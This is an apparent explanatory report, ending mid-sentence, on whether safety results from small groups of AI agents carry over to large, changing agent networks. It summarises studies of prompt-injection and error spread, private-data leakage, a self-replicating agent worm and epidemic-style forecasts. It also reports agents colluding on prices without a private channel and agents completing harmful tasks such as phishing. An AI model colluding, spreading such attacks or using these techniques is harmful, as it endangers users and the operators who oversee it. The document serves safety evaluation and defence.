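# Extrapolating safety findings from small fixed groups of AI agents to large, changing networks

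## What small multi-agent safety tests measure, and what changes at scale

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents whose outputs affect one another. Each agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, run in a loop in which it can read messages, keep a memory and take actions with tools such as a web browser. Companies use groups of agents to divide up large jobs. Safety researchers study these groups because agents that behave well alone can fail together. A mistake, or an instruction an attacker has hidden in a web page, can spread from one agent to the rest through ordinary messages. Most of these studies use about two to ten agents with fixed connections, but some groups now in use have hundreds or thousands of agents, and their members and connections change during the job. Anyone approving such a system needs to know whether safety results measured in a small group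 will hold in the large one.

### Agents, messages and topologies

*Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses a common procedure to study how private data leaks among four to six agents. In each round, an agent receives its own previous answer, the note it kept in memory, and the latest answers of the agents linked to it, and uses them to write a new answer and a new note. If two agents aren't linked, words from one can reach the other only if an agent in between repeats them.

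Group size, written N, is the number of agents that can affect one another. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, counts agents by whether they interact, regardless of how many models are involved. Ten agents running on one model count as ten if they exchange messages, share stored information or vote together. A single agent that plans, criticises and checks its own draft counts as one. By the same reasoning, 300 agents that work alone are 300 groups of one.

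The topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. A few standard patterns recur in the literature, and it isn't obvious from their names how differently they grow. The table lists the number of two-way links in each pattern and the most steps a message may need to get from one agent to another.

| Topology | Who exchanges messages | With 5 agents | With 300 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
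| Chain | Each agent with its neighbours in a line | 4 links, 4 steps | 299 links, 299 steps |
| Ring | As in a chain, with the two ends joined | 5 links, 2 steps | 300 links, 150 steps |
| Star | Every agent with one central agent, the hub | 4 links, 2 steps | 299 links, 2 steps |
| Tree | Each agent with one superior and up to two subordinates | 4 links, 3 steps | 299 links, 15 steps |
| Complete graph, or mesh | Every agent with every other | 10 links, 1 step | 44,850 links, 1 step |

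Debate often appears in the same lists, but it is more a procedure than a pattern of links. Several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and then a vote or a judge decides the result. The agents are usually linked in a complete graph.

Suppose five agents in a chain write a sales report: a planner, a researcher, an analyst, a reviewer and a writer. The planner has read an outdated notice that the sales figures have moved to a new database, and it tells the researcher to use that database. The researcher sends the analyst a table of figures without mentioning the notice. The analyst calculates a growth rate from the table and sends it to the reviewer. The reviewer checks the arithmetic, finds it correct and passes the result to the writer, who puts it in the report. The error has spread from one agent to all five in four messages, and neither the reviewer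 nor the writer could have recognised it from the text they received alone.

The stale notice comes from an experiment in *From Spark to Fire*, in which Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a similar notice in the first agent's instructions in six software frameworks for building agent groups. In chains, the error advanced one step at a time, as above. In stars, it spread to all the workers once the hub accepted it, and in meshes it contaminated nearly every agent within three message steps. Every agent ended up infected in five of the six frameworks, including some with a dedicated reviewer.

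Where an error began mattered as much as the pattern of connections between agents. In two star-shaped frameworks, an error that began at the hub spread to 100% of the system, while one that began at an outer agent spread to 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

Evidence on which topologies are safer is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that complete graphs and stars with an added outer ring leaked most, chains and trees leaked least, and changing the model shifted the amounts but not the broad order. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), the order depended on the model. The star was by far the riskiest for Qwen3-VL (37% on the study's measure of harm, against 20–21% for chain and mesh), the mesh was riskiest for Llama 70B, and GPT-5.4 stayed at or below 3% in every topology. The two studies measured different failures, so both may be right, but a ranking from one model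 and one kind of failure is a weak basis for choosing another system's topology. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which studies attacks whose separate fragments look harmless, warns that testing a single topology can mislead, and reports the lowest, mean and highest success rates across several.

All these tests used a fixed topology, meaning the experimenters set the links between agents before the run. In a runtime-generated topology, the agents or their software create the links during the run, and there may be no diagram beforehand.

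### Failure rate, speed of spread and defence effectiveness

People usually want to extrapolate one of three quantities from a small test to a large network. The first is the failure rate, which is how often the group goes wrong. For deliberate attacks, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of runs, or of agents, in which the attack has its intended effect. Counting by run or by agent can give very different results. Suppose a test puts one compromised agent (one that an attacker controls) in a group with four others, and in 60 of 100 runs it compromises exactly one of the four, and none in the other 40. The attack success rate is 60% per run but 15% per agent (60 out of 400). If the group had 299 other agents instead of four and the per-agent rate stayed at 15%, then unless the agents' outcomes were very strongly correlated, at least one agent would be compromised in almost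 every run. The per-run rate would rise to about 100% although no agent had become easier to attack.

Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution is a security evaluation of multi-agent systems. Thirteen calculated an attack success rate, but the events they counted differed so much that a 60% rate in one isn't comparable to a 60% rate in another. Yang and colleagues recommend stating whether each rate is per agent, per message or per run.

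Attack success rates can differ widely even when the unit and topology are the same. LangGraph and CrewAI both arrange agents in a star. Xie and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the false claim reached the group's final product. When they added phrases such as "per company policy" to the claim, the attack succeeded in every LangGraph run on all three sets of tasks, but in only 32–52% of CrewAI runs.

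Speed of spread is how quickly a failure moves through the group, measured in rounds, messages or minutes. Xie and colleagues tracked it as error coverage, the fraction of agents relying on the false claim after each message step. Liu and colleagues recorded separately how much private data the attacking agent finally obtained and the round in which the first item appeared. Most of the leakage happened in the early rounds, then slowed. Two groups can end with the same damage but reach it at very different speeds, and the speed determines whether a monitor or a person has time to step in. If speed is measured in rounds, judging whether there is enough time also requires knowing how long a round lasts in the deployed system.

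Defence effectiveness is how much a safeguard reduces failures or slows them, compared with the same system undefended. Xie and colleagues built a filter that breaks each message into single claims and checks them against claims already confirmed. It prevented final infection in at least 89% of runs. If every undefended run would have ended in infection, the filter reduced infections by at least 89%. If only 47% would have, a drop to 11% is a reduction of about 77%. The reduction therefore depends on the undefended infection rate, which may differ in a larger network.

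### Networks of hundreds and thousands of agents

Large groups of agents were in use by 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) describes how the company's agents solved a famous problem about the motion of fluids. The agents worked in groups and could communicate within their group. The group that found the solution had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. Work on the problem produced 2.7 million messages, and the agents reached the solution about 88 hours after the first ones started.

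Ordinary customers can also start large groups. *Agent Swarm*, a help page from Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, describes a product in which a main agent creates and directs up to 300 sub-agents for a single task, with no predefined roles. That capacity dates from a release on 20 April 2026. The topology is generated at runtime but appears to be close to a simple star, because the sub-agents keep their own notes and report only key conclusions to the main agent. Spread between sub-agents therefore probably depends more on what the main agent accepts and passes on than on how many sub-agents there are.

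### How size can change a result

Larger networks expose more agents to each failure. An agent whose messages reach 50 others can spread a failure to more agents than one whose messages reach four, even if each exposure is no more likely to spread it.

Rare failures also have more chances to start in a large network. Suppose each message has a one in a thousand chance of triggering a failure, independently of the rest. A test run of 50 messages has about a 5% chance of showing even one failure, while 2.7 million messages would be expected to produce 2,700.

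Assuming that agents fail independently is optimistic, however. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents built on the same model were started at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of a shared code project the same name. If agents make the same mistake in the same situation, their failures cluster. The average number of failures may still match the calculation, but many runs will have none and a few will have many agents failing at once. A short series of small tests is likely to miss those few runs.

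A group may also behave in qualitatively different ways beyond some size. Five people at dinner usually hold one conversation, but a group of twenty usually splits into several without being told to. Averaging over more five-person dinners would not reveal this change.

Evidence of such a change among agents is harder to get than evidence of gradual decline. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game over 12 hours. As the groups grew, the share of proposed code changes that made it into the shared project fell, steeply for the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Several newer models kept the share high, mostly by having each agent stay within its own files. This share measures coordination rather than safety, and its decline does not establish a threshold. But the results show that the effect of group size can depend on the model, so a size limit found for one generation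 may not apply to the next.

Finally, members and links can change during the run, so agents that join later may miss a warning given to the original members. OpenAI's effort included such changes. Staff moved agents from other problems to the fluid problem, gave them a result that another group had found, replaced the underlying model with a further-trained version when one became available, and passed useful findings between groups. A failure rate measured on the first day would have been for an earlier version of the model, in groups with a different makeup from those on the last day.

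Changing membership also undermines guarantees stated as fractions of the membership. A voting rule may be safe as long as fewer than a third of the members are malicious, but Yang and colleagues point out that this fraction can change when agents can join or create others during a run. The guarantee then depends on whatever determines who counts as a member.

### Why the tests stay small

Cost is the most obvious reason these tests use small groups. Liu and colleagues tested six topologies at three sizes, varied the positions of the attacker and its target within each, and ran every configuration three times for up to ten rounds. Even with at most six agents, they ran only a third of the possible placements in the tree topology to save money. The number of ordered attacker-target pairs grows from 20 with five agents to 89,700 with 300.

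Small groups also make causes easier to find. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. The experimenters then removed all direct communication, and the agents still matched prices to the penny through the public list of offers. This one change showed that the agents could collude without the private channel. In a network of thousands, with several routes between any two agents, the same experiment would require finding and closing every route. Detailed records do not remove this difficulty. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations and found that 20 kept full records of their runs, but only one of those 20 reported an explicit map of which events depended on which.

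The same audit shows how little current tests resemble the large systems. Membership was fixed in 42 of the 44 evaluations, and the other two allowed only limited creation of new agents under a single administrator. Thirty-eight evaluations reported their topology, but only 18 gave an exact number of agents, so readers of the other 26 cannot tell how much larger a proposed deployment would be than the system tested.

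Testing every system at full size before deployment is seldom realistic, and rejecting every small result would discard most of what researchers know. Researchers therefore need to work out which measured quantities carry over to a larger, changing network, what must be true of both systems for that to happen, and how to check it with reasonable resources.

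## Recording what the small study varied and what it held fixed

When researchers measure a failure in a small study, they vary a few parts of the setup of agents, models, messages and scoring, and keep the rest fixed. The fixed parts can still affect the result, and they may differ in a larger network.

In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) connected six agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model of that year, in five topologies. One agent was an attacker instructed to argue for false answers, and the other five were honest. Over ten rounds, the agents judged 153 statements true or false while reading their neighbours' answers. In the star topology, the honest agents' average accuracy fell from 95.0% before any messages to 66.8% at the end, a relative drop of 29.7%. In the chain topology, it fell from 93.5% to 84.2%. Yu and colleagues concluded that highly connected networks are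 more vulnerable.

Some of the study's results fit that conclusion poorly. The complete graph, the densest of the five topologies, ended with 80.4% accuracy, second only to the chain. It also finished best on 113 school maths problems, although less than three percentage points separated all five topologies.

The star also had more links than a plain star. Yu and colleagues give its network efficiency as 0.833, where efficiency is one divided by the number of steps between two agents, averaged over all pairs. Six agents make 15 pairs. If L pairs have a direct link and the rest are two steps apart, the efficiency is (L + (15 − L)/2)/15, which is 0.833 when L is 10. A plain star has five links and an efficiency of 0.667. Ten links fit a hub whose outer agents are also linked in a ring, and the published figure for the attacker's centrality fits an attacker at the hub. In the chain, the attacker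 was at one end.

The 29.7% comes from comparing an attacker whose output five agents read directly with an attacker whose output one agent reads directly. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the topology from that of the attacker's position.

### Six studies side by side

Two further studies planted a failure and traced its effect. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) made one of six GPT-3.5 agents give a wrong answer and checked whether the group's final answer changed, then repeated the test with a correct answer. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) had five agents predict people's income, reoffending or return to hospital. They replaced some agents' answers with decisions based only on gender and counted how many later decisions changed.

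The table sets these beside the studies from the previous section.

| Study | Agents | Rounds and sample | Failure | Most affected | Least affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 6 | 10 rounds, 3 runs | Honest agents give false answers | Star with ring | Chain |
| Shen and colleagues | 6 | 1,000 questions | Final answer becomes wrong | Complete graph | Chain |
| Xie and colleagues, codeword test | 5 | 5 rounds, 20 trials per topology | Agents repeat a planted codeword | Star | Chain with some two-way links |
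| Liu and colleagues | 4–6 | Up to 10 rounds, 3 repeats | Attacker obtains private data | Complete graph, for two of four models | Chain or tree, for the same two |
| *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* | 4–5 | 304 harmful tasks | Group completes a harmful task | Depends on task and model | Depends on task and model |
| Chataigner and colleagues | 5 | 3–6 rounds, 5 runs | Planted bias changes decisions | Chain and ring | Complete graph and mesh |

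The row for Xie and colleagues covers only a calibration test, in which the "error" was a meaningless random codeword. Their runs on real software frameworks, described in the previous section, used four agents in chains and stars and only three in meshes. One agent acted at each message step, so when an error contaminated nearly every agent in a mesh within three steps, each agent had accepted it at about its first turn. This shows how readily agents accept errors, but it gives no reason to expect an error to contaminate 300 agents in three steps, since only three of them would have acted.

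Topology names mean different things in different studies. "Mesh" means a complete graph in Xie and colleagues' codeword test, but in *Corrupting Ties* each agent in a mesh reads three of the other four. In Shen and colleagues' "fully connected" graph, messages travel only one way, so the first agent reads nobody and the last reads all five others. In Yu and colleagues' complete graph, every agent reads every other agent in every round.

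### Why the rankings disagree

Shen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both found that dense graphs fail more. Chataigner and colleagues found nearly the reverse. With Gemma-4-26B, one of their models, a biased answer planted in the chain changed 17% of later decisions when it came from the first agent and 30% when it came from the fourth. In the complete graph, decisions barely changed for any model until the researchers had replaced the answers of four out of five agents.

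A likely reason is that links carry corrections as well as errors. Shen and colleagues found that a planted error had up to 19% less effect in a chain than in the full graph, and a planted correct answer had 10.5% more effect in the full graph than in the chain. These are differences in a score that gives less weight to agents with many links, so they don't mean 19% fewer wrong answers. Accuracy was highest at intermediate densities.

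If that is right, the effect of extra links depends on whether other agents can undo the failure. Once the attacker has someone's date of birth, for example, other agents can't undo the leak, so each extra link only adds exposure. But four unaffected agents can argue against a biased prediction. This difference would explain why Liu and colleagues and Chataigner and colleagues disagree, although neither team tested it.

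How long the source of a failure stays active may also matter. The attacker in *NetSafe* argued for false answers in every round. Chataigner and colleagues replaced an agent's answer in a single round, then let that agent answer normally after seeing the other agents' unbiased answers. In the complete graph, the planted answer's influence on that agent shrank from one round to the next. A deployed network could face a brief failure, such as one agent reading a stale document once, or a persistent one, such as a compromised agent that keeps sending the same instruction.

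*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* is the strongest evidence against a general ranking, and its results differ more clearly between tasks than between models. When GPT-4o carried out harmful requests in a web browser, the star was the least safe, completing 31% of them, compared with 16% for the chain and 7% for the mesh. When the same model wrote malicious code, the star was the safest, completing 17.5% of requests, compared with 20.6% for the mesh and 42.5% for the chain.

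The evidence that the mesh is riskiest for Llama 70B is much weaker. The mesh completed 36 of 100 harmful tasks and the star 35, a difference of one task. The star's lead for Qwen3-VL is much larger and would rarely arise by chance. GPT-5.4 completed so few browser tasks in any topology that its results give little basis for ranking the topologies.

The leak study has the same weakness at low rates. Its dataset contains 104 private items, so one item is about one percentage point. With six GPT-4o-mini agents, the tree leaked most (5.3%) and the complete graph leaked 4.3%, a difference of about one item. Llama-3.1-70B showed the reverse order. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the finer ranking of the networks varies more for models that leak little.

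According to Liu and colleagues, a study of groups containing faulty agents (Huang and colleagues, 2024) suggests another ordering, in which hierarchies can be more resilient than flat or fully connected groups.

A ranking of topologies that changes from task to task with five agents gives no basis for ranking them with 300. Findings about an agent's position in the network have better support. Xie et al. and Chataigner et al. disagree about meshes, but both found that a failure starting at the hub of a star does far more damage than one starting at its edge. In *Corrupting Ties*, planting an answer in the hub changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions for Qwen3-8B, whereas planting it in one to three outer agents left the hub's final decision almost unchanged. It makes sense to ask who can influence the hub in larger networks too, even where these percentages don't apply.

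### What changed along with the topology

A difference between two topologies is only evidence about links if nothing else changed. In most of these studies something else did.

In the complete graph and the mesh of Chataigner and colleagues, all five agents first answered independently, then revised their answers twice, and a majority vote decided. In the chain, each agent spoke once after reading only its predecessor's answer, and the last agent decided alone. The complete graph's advantage could come from its links, its independent first answers, its revisions or its vote. The vote certainly contributed, because when the researchers replaced four answers in the mesh's second round, 10% of Qwen3-8B's individual decisions changed but only 5% of the group's did. A 300-agent network could have as many links per agent but no vote, and then the 5% figure would be the wrong one to carry over.

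In *Architecture Matters*, the star had five agents and the chain and mesh had four. More importantly, the star's specialist agents had less information. The hub saw the user's whole request but sent each specialist a single instruction, such as filling in the subject line of an email, so the specialist never saw that the email was a phishing attempt. Agents in the mesh could see the goal and refuse. The results may therefore reflect the hiding of the task's purpose more than the star's links, and a larger star whose hub passes on the full request could behave quite differently.

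The same study varied the number of specialists in the star, but adding a specialist also changed how the tools were divided among the agents, so the results don't isolate the effect of group size. With GPT-4o, the completion rate for browser tasks was 38% with two specialists, 27% with three and 31% with four. For malicious code, the rate fell from 25.6% to 23.8% to 17.5%.

The number of rounds also matters because it limits how far a message can travel. Xie and colleagues ran their codeword test for five rounds, and a message needs only four steps to cross a five-agent chain, so every agent had a chance to receive the codeword. In a 300-agent chain, five rounds would carry it to at most five agents beyond the first, and the final share affected would be tiny however readily the agents passed it on. Liu and colleagues' finding that leaks level off after three or four rounds has the same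 limit, because no two of their agents were more than five steps apart. In a network with longer paths, private data could still be reaching distant agents for the first time long after round four.

### The attacker's position and share of the group

Averages over agents' positions can change with network size even when no agent behaves differently. Liu and colleagues tested three placements in a six-agent star on Llama-3.1-70B. The attacker obtained 30.8% of the private data when the hub held it, 26.0% when the attacker was the hub, and 12.8% when the attacker and the agent holding the data were both outer agents. The 23.2% they report for the star is the simple average of these three figures.

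That average, 23.2%, gives each kind of placement equal weight, but 20 of the 30 ways to place an attacker and a target among six agents put both at the edge. Random placement would therefore give an average of 18.0%. In a star of 300 agents, almost every placement is at the edge, and the average would be 12.9% even if all three rates stayed the same. The difference between 23.2% and 12.9% would then come only from how often each placement occurs, and would not show that larger stars resist leaks better.

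This is clearer in a chain. Among six agents, an attacker next to the target obtained 22–28% of the data, and one at the opposite end obtained 1.3%. Neighbours make up a third of all pairs in a six-agent chain but only 0.7% in a 300-agent chain. The average share obtained would therefore fall towards zero as the chain grew, but an attacker who could choose a place beside the target might obtain as much as before. For a deliberate attack, the result from the most damaging position an attacker could plausibly reach is usually a better guide to the risk than the average.

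Every placement in the complete graph is equivalent, yet three placements of the same six agents gave leak rates of 22.4%, 26.0% and 27.6%. Noise can therefore produce differences of about five percentage points in this study, even when topology and distance are the same.

The attacker's share of the group also changes with size. One attacker is 20% of a group of five agents but only 0.3% of a group of 300, where keeping the share at 20% would take 60 attackers. Anyone claiming that a failure rate holds at scale needs to specify whether the number of attackers or their share stays fixed.

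What each agent reads may matter more than either. In *NetSafe*'s ringed star, each outer agent read three others, one of them the attacker. In the complete graph, each honest agent read five others, again including the attacker, and accuracy fell by about half as much. The additional messages from honest agents could explain the difference by diluting the attacker's, although the tree did worse than the complete graph even though only two agents read the attacker directly. In a complete graph of 300 agents with one attacker, each honest agent would read 299 others, including the attacker.

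Whether dilution protects an agent depends on how the agent uses its messages. If it weighs opinions and follows the majority, it should become harder to mislead as honest messages multiply. But an agent that carries out any instruction it finds convincing can be misled by one bad message, and 298 harmless ones may give it no protection. None of these six studies compared the two cases as group size increased.

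### A record for any small study

Many papers don't give enough information to make these checks. Most of the evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited don't state an exact number of agents. Nearly all kept membership fixed, so they can rarely support a claim about a network that agents can join or leave. Chataigner and colleagues, by contrast, explain that they chose five agents to limit computing costs and that their groups do not capture the scale or variety of real systems.

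The table below lists what to record about a small study before extrapolating from it. The middle column gives the entries for *NetSafe*'s 29.7% result, and the last column gives the matching question about the larger network.

| Record | Entry for the 29.7% result | Question for the larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Failure and unit | Accuracy on true/false statements, averaged over five honest agents | Does harm follow from one agent's error, or only from the group's final output? |
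| Comparison | The same agents before they exchanged messages | How often does the network fail with no attacker? |
| Agents and models | Six agents, all on GPT-4o-mini | How many agents can affect one another, and which models do they use? |
| Links | A hub and an outer ring, ten two-way links | How many others does each agent read, and how many read it? |
| Source of failure | One attacker at the hub, active in every round | Which positions can an attacker reach, with how many agents, and for how long? |
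| Information | Every agent saw the whole question | Do agents see the whole task or only fragments? |
| Timing | All agents answered together for ten rounds; longest path two steps | Is there time for a message to cross the network? |
| Decision rule | None; the researchers scored each agent separately | Does a vote, a hub or the last agent decide? |
| Sample | 153 statements, three runs | How large a difference could the test have missed? |
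| Membership | The same six agents throughout | Can agents join, leave or create others? |
| Defence | None beyond the model's own training | Which safeguards are active, and where? |
| Varied on purpose | Topology | Does the larger network differ in this respect? |
| Changed along with it | The attacker's position and number of direct readers | Which of these caused the result? |

The comparison row is easy to overlook. The 29.7% fall is measured from the agents' accuracy before they talked, and some of it might have occurred without an attacker. Chataigner and colleagues avoided this problem by running every group with and without the planted answer. They also compared the runs without a planted answer with one another, and decisions changed substantially between these runs for three of the six model configurations. Only change beyond that level counts as an effect of the planted answer.

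Each row where the small study and the larger network differ marks an assumption that needs its own evidence. If the paper leaves a row empty, it may be possible to fill it from the researchers' code or message logs. Otherwise the row should stay empty, because a label such as "star" is not enough to work out which agents could read whose messages.

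## Forecasting spread from a per-contact rate

Suppose a small study measures how often a compromised agent compromised another by messaging it. The simplest forecast for a larger network multiplies that rate by the number of agents each compromised agent will message there.

The per-contact rate, p, is the probability that one compromised agent compromises another in a single contact. The fan-out, k, is the number of other agents that one agent's message reaches in a given period. Their product is the reproduction number:

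R = k × p

R is the expected number of new compromises that one compromised agent causes among agents not yet affected. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for diseases. When R is 0.5, 100 compromised agents compromise about 50 more, those 50 compromise about 25, and the spread dies out. When R is 2, 100 compromised agents compromise about 200 more, those 200 compromise about 400, and the spread keeps growing until few unaffected agents remain. The dividing line, R = 1, is called the epidemic threshold.

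The period has to cover the whole time an agent stays compromised. If an agent messages five new agents a day and its operator resets it after ten days, k is 50, not 5.

Spread can still do damage when R is below 1. One compromised agent leads on average to a total of 1 + R + R² + …, or 1/(1 − R), compromised agents, including itself. That is 2 agents when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. Researchers can hardly distinguish the last two values from each other, or from an R above 1, in a test with five agents, because at most five can be compromised.

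The speed of spread depends on both R and the generation interval, the time between an agent's compromise and the compromises it causes. When R is 2, one compromised agent leads to more than 500 within eight generations. Eight generations take eight minutes if agents answer one another within a minute, and eight days if they exchange messages once a day. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports both quantities for groups of running agents. It also shows R falling below 1 as uninfected agents run out, so a forecast from the starting value of R describes only the early phase.

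### The same rate in different channels

If the per-contact rate is 2% and a compromised agent sends one message to one neighbour, R is 0.02. If it posts the same message on a forum that every agent reads, the fan-out is the number of agents minus one. R then reaches 1 with 51 agents and about 10 with 500, even though each agent is just as hard to compromise as before.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, make this argument about agents that trade shares. They took p from published tests of how often models obey instructions hidden in material they read. They then calculated the chance that one compromised agent starts an outbreak that never dies out. Let q be the chance that the spread does die out. Each of the k readers either escapes compromise, with probability 1 − p, or becomes compromised and starts a chain that itself dies out, with probability p × q. All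 k readers must meet one of these conditions, so

q = (1 − p + pq)^k

The smallest solution between 0 and 1, q, is the chance that the spread dies out, and 1 − q is the chance of an outbreak. The table gives results for three models, which newer ones have since replaced.

| Model and rate used as p | Smallest fan-out with R above 1 | Outbreak chance, 5 readers | 10 readers | 20 readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
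| Claude Opus 4.6, 10.7% | 10 | 0% | 14% | 85% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 27.2% | 4 | 57% | 95% | Over 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 29.6% | 4 | 67% | 97% | Over 99% |

Spread depends only on the chance that a message compromises each reader, multiplied by the number of readers. Making a model ten times harder to compromise therefore doesn't reduce spread if its messages reach ten times as many agents. Cutting the number of agents that can read a message reduces spread as much as hardening the model by the same factor.

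The outbreak chances are probably too high. An agent may obey a hidden instruction without passing it on, so Wang and Saxena call their rates upper reference points for p. The calculation also assumes that each newly compromised agent reaches new readers. On a forum everyone reads the same posts, so the second compromised agent reaches the same readers as the first. In an 11-agent forum with p at 10.7%, R is 1.07, but an outbreak can't continue forever with only ten targets. In small forums, an R above the threshold is therefore a poor guide to how many agents an attack will reach.

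Some failures reach many agents without passing from one to another, and R doesn't cover them. Wang and Saxena also simulated a market in which every agent read the same fake headline and decided whether to sell, with no agent compromising another. When the agents copied the measured decisions of the model DeepSeek-v4-flash, the market crashed in 93% of runs with 200 agents and in every run with 400. When each agent instead traded on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, the market crashed in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but still crashed in 97% with 600. For a failure with a common source, the useful numbers are how many agents read the source and how many act on it at once.

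### What a test with no successes can rule out

Small tests often end without a single successful attack. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent contacts is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n. This is the usual 95% upper bound. With no successes in 60 contacts, the bound is 4.9%. At a fan-out of 100, the test is therefore compatible with an R of almost 5.

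To show that R is below 1 in this way, a tester needs about three clean contacts for every agent that a message will reach. A fan-out of 100 takes 299 contacts, and a 500-agent forum takes about 1,500. A five-agent group can supply them if the tester repeats the run often enough, so the tester doesn't necessarily need more agents. But the trials must be independent, because repeating the same 20 conversations three times gives less information than running 60 different ones.

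Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, apply the same formula to their data. Some of the agents they tested did nothing harmful in 20 ordinary tasks, which is consistent with a harm rate of up to 13.9%. They add that even this figure is calculated as if the 20 tasks were interchangeable, which they were not.

A single success leaves the rate nearly as uncertain. One success in 50 contacts gives the 2% used above, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05% to 10.6%. For a forum of 500 agents, that puts R anywhere between 0.25 and 53.

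### Adding recovery

Compromised agents can recover, because operators reset them, sessions end, and some correct themselves. The standard way to include recovery is the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, in which every agent is either infected or susceptible, and an agent that recovers can be infected again.

Let i be the infected share of the network, k the number of contacts per agent in one cycle, and γ (gamma) the probability that an infected agent recovers during a cycle. In each cycle, the infected share changes by

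k × p × i × (1 − i) − γ × i

The first term gives new infections. It includes the factor 1 − i because contact with an already infected agent causes no new infection. The second term gives recoveries. An infection lasts 1/γ cycles on average, so one infected agent causes R = kp/γ new infections before it recovers. If R is above 1, the infected share settles at 1 − 1/R, where new infections and recoveries balance.

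With ten contacts per cycle, a per-contact rate of 2% and a recovery rate of 5%, R is 4 and three quarters of the agents end up infected. Raising the recovery rate to 10% lowers R to 2 and the infected share to half. At a recovery rate of 40%, R is 0.5 and the infection disappears.

The model assumes a well-mixed population, in which every agent is equally likely to meet every other. If agents keep contacting the same few neighbours, more of their contacts are with agents already infected, and the spread slows.

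### AgentWorm's projection for 40,000 agents

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed published forecast of this kind in *AgentWorm*. They built a self-replicating attack on OpenClaw, open-source software for running personal agents, which had more than 40,000 active copies. In each of 2,250 trials, an infected agent tried to infect another. A trial succeeded only if the target stored the malicious instructions, acted on them after a restart and then sent them on. The overall success rate was 63%, ranging from 40% for the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5.

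Zhang and colleagues then projected the spread through 40,000 agents with the SIS model. They assumed that each agent has five contacts per cycle and that 5% of infected agents recover in each cycle. They converted both per-cycle figures to continuous rates before dividing them:

Threshold ratio = ln(1 + kp) / −ln(1 − γ)

At the measured success rates, the ratio is between 21 and 32, far above the threshold of 1, and the infected share settles at 95–97%.

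Repeating the calculation with a round success rate of 0.6 and five contacts per cycle gives kp = 3. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, and −ln(0.95) is 0.0513. Their ratio is about 27, so the infected share is 1 − 1/27, or 96%. The next table changes only the number of contacts.

| Contacts per cycle | Threshold ratio | Infected share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27 | 96% |
| 1 | 9.2 | 89% |
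| 0.5 | 5.1 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 1.14 | 12% |
| 0.08 | 0.91 | 0% |

With one contact every ten cycles, the same attack infects 12% of agents instead of 96%, and with slightly fewer contacts it dies out. The formula treats the contact rate k and the success rate p alike, so an error in either distorts the forecast equally. But Zhang and colleagues measured the success rate in thousands of trials and assumed the contact rate. Their figure of five contacts per cycle may suit agents in a busy group chat, but an OpenClaw agent that talks only to its owner has no contact with other agents.

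The figure of 40,000 agents is also an assumption. It isn't used to calculate the threshold ratio or the infected share, only to convert 96% into 38,400 agents. The 38,400 is meaningful only if messages can travel between all 40,000 copies. If the copies form thousands of separate groups, an infection that starts in one group stays there.

Zhang and colleagues varied some of these inputs. When half of infected agents recover in each cycle, the infected share falls to between 37% and 58%, depending on the model. At that recovery rate and the overall success rate of 63%, the infection dies out if agents have only one contact per cycle. They conclude that cleaning up infected agents cannot by itself prevent a large outbreak, but this holds only if agents have at least two contacts per cycle.

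The measured rate also depends on the test conditions. Each trial allowed up to three attempts, and the first attempt succeeded in only 22–62% of trials, depending on the model. When agents passed the attack on by retyping it, the wording drifted, and 74% of attempts succeeded at each further step, compared with 96% when an add-on package carried it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues also expect lower rates in real channels, where other messages compete for the agent's attention and people may notice the attack. Halving the success rate to 0.3 still leaves 94% infected at five contacts per cycle, but ends the outbreak at 0.1 contacts per cycle.

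The trials' success rate is too low for forecasting spread, because spread depends on whether the target passes the attack on, and some targets did so while refusing to carry out the harmful action. Kimi-K2.5 passed it on in 55% of trials, although only 40% counted as successes. When Zhang and colleagues blocked agents from running unapproved commands, the success rate fell to zero across four models, yet agents still passed the attack on in 70% of trials. A forecast based on that success rate would give R = 0 even though the attack was still spreading.

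### Networks with several types of agents

A single p and a single k treat all agents as alike. Suppose instead that a large network contains planners and workers, with these average numbers of new compromises:

| | New planners compromised | New workers compromised |
|---|---|---|
| By each compromised planner | 0 | 8 |
| By each compromised worker | 0.2 | 0 |

Neither type can sustain an infection on its own. But one planner compromises eight workers, and those eight compromise an average of 1.6 planners. The number of compromised planners therefore grows by a factor of 1.6 every two generations, or about 1.26 per generation.

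With more types, the same reasoning requires treating a table like this one as a matrix. Multiplying the current numbers of compromised agents by the matrix gives the numbers in the next generation. For certain mixes of agents, this multiplication changes the total but not the proportions, and the factor of change is an eigenvalue of the matrix. The largest absolute value among the eigenvalues is called the spectral radius. It is the long-run growth factor per generation, so it replaces R, and the threshold is still 1.

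For two types, let a and d be the new compromises within each type, and b and c those from one type to the other. The spectral radius is

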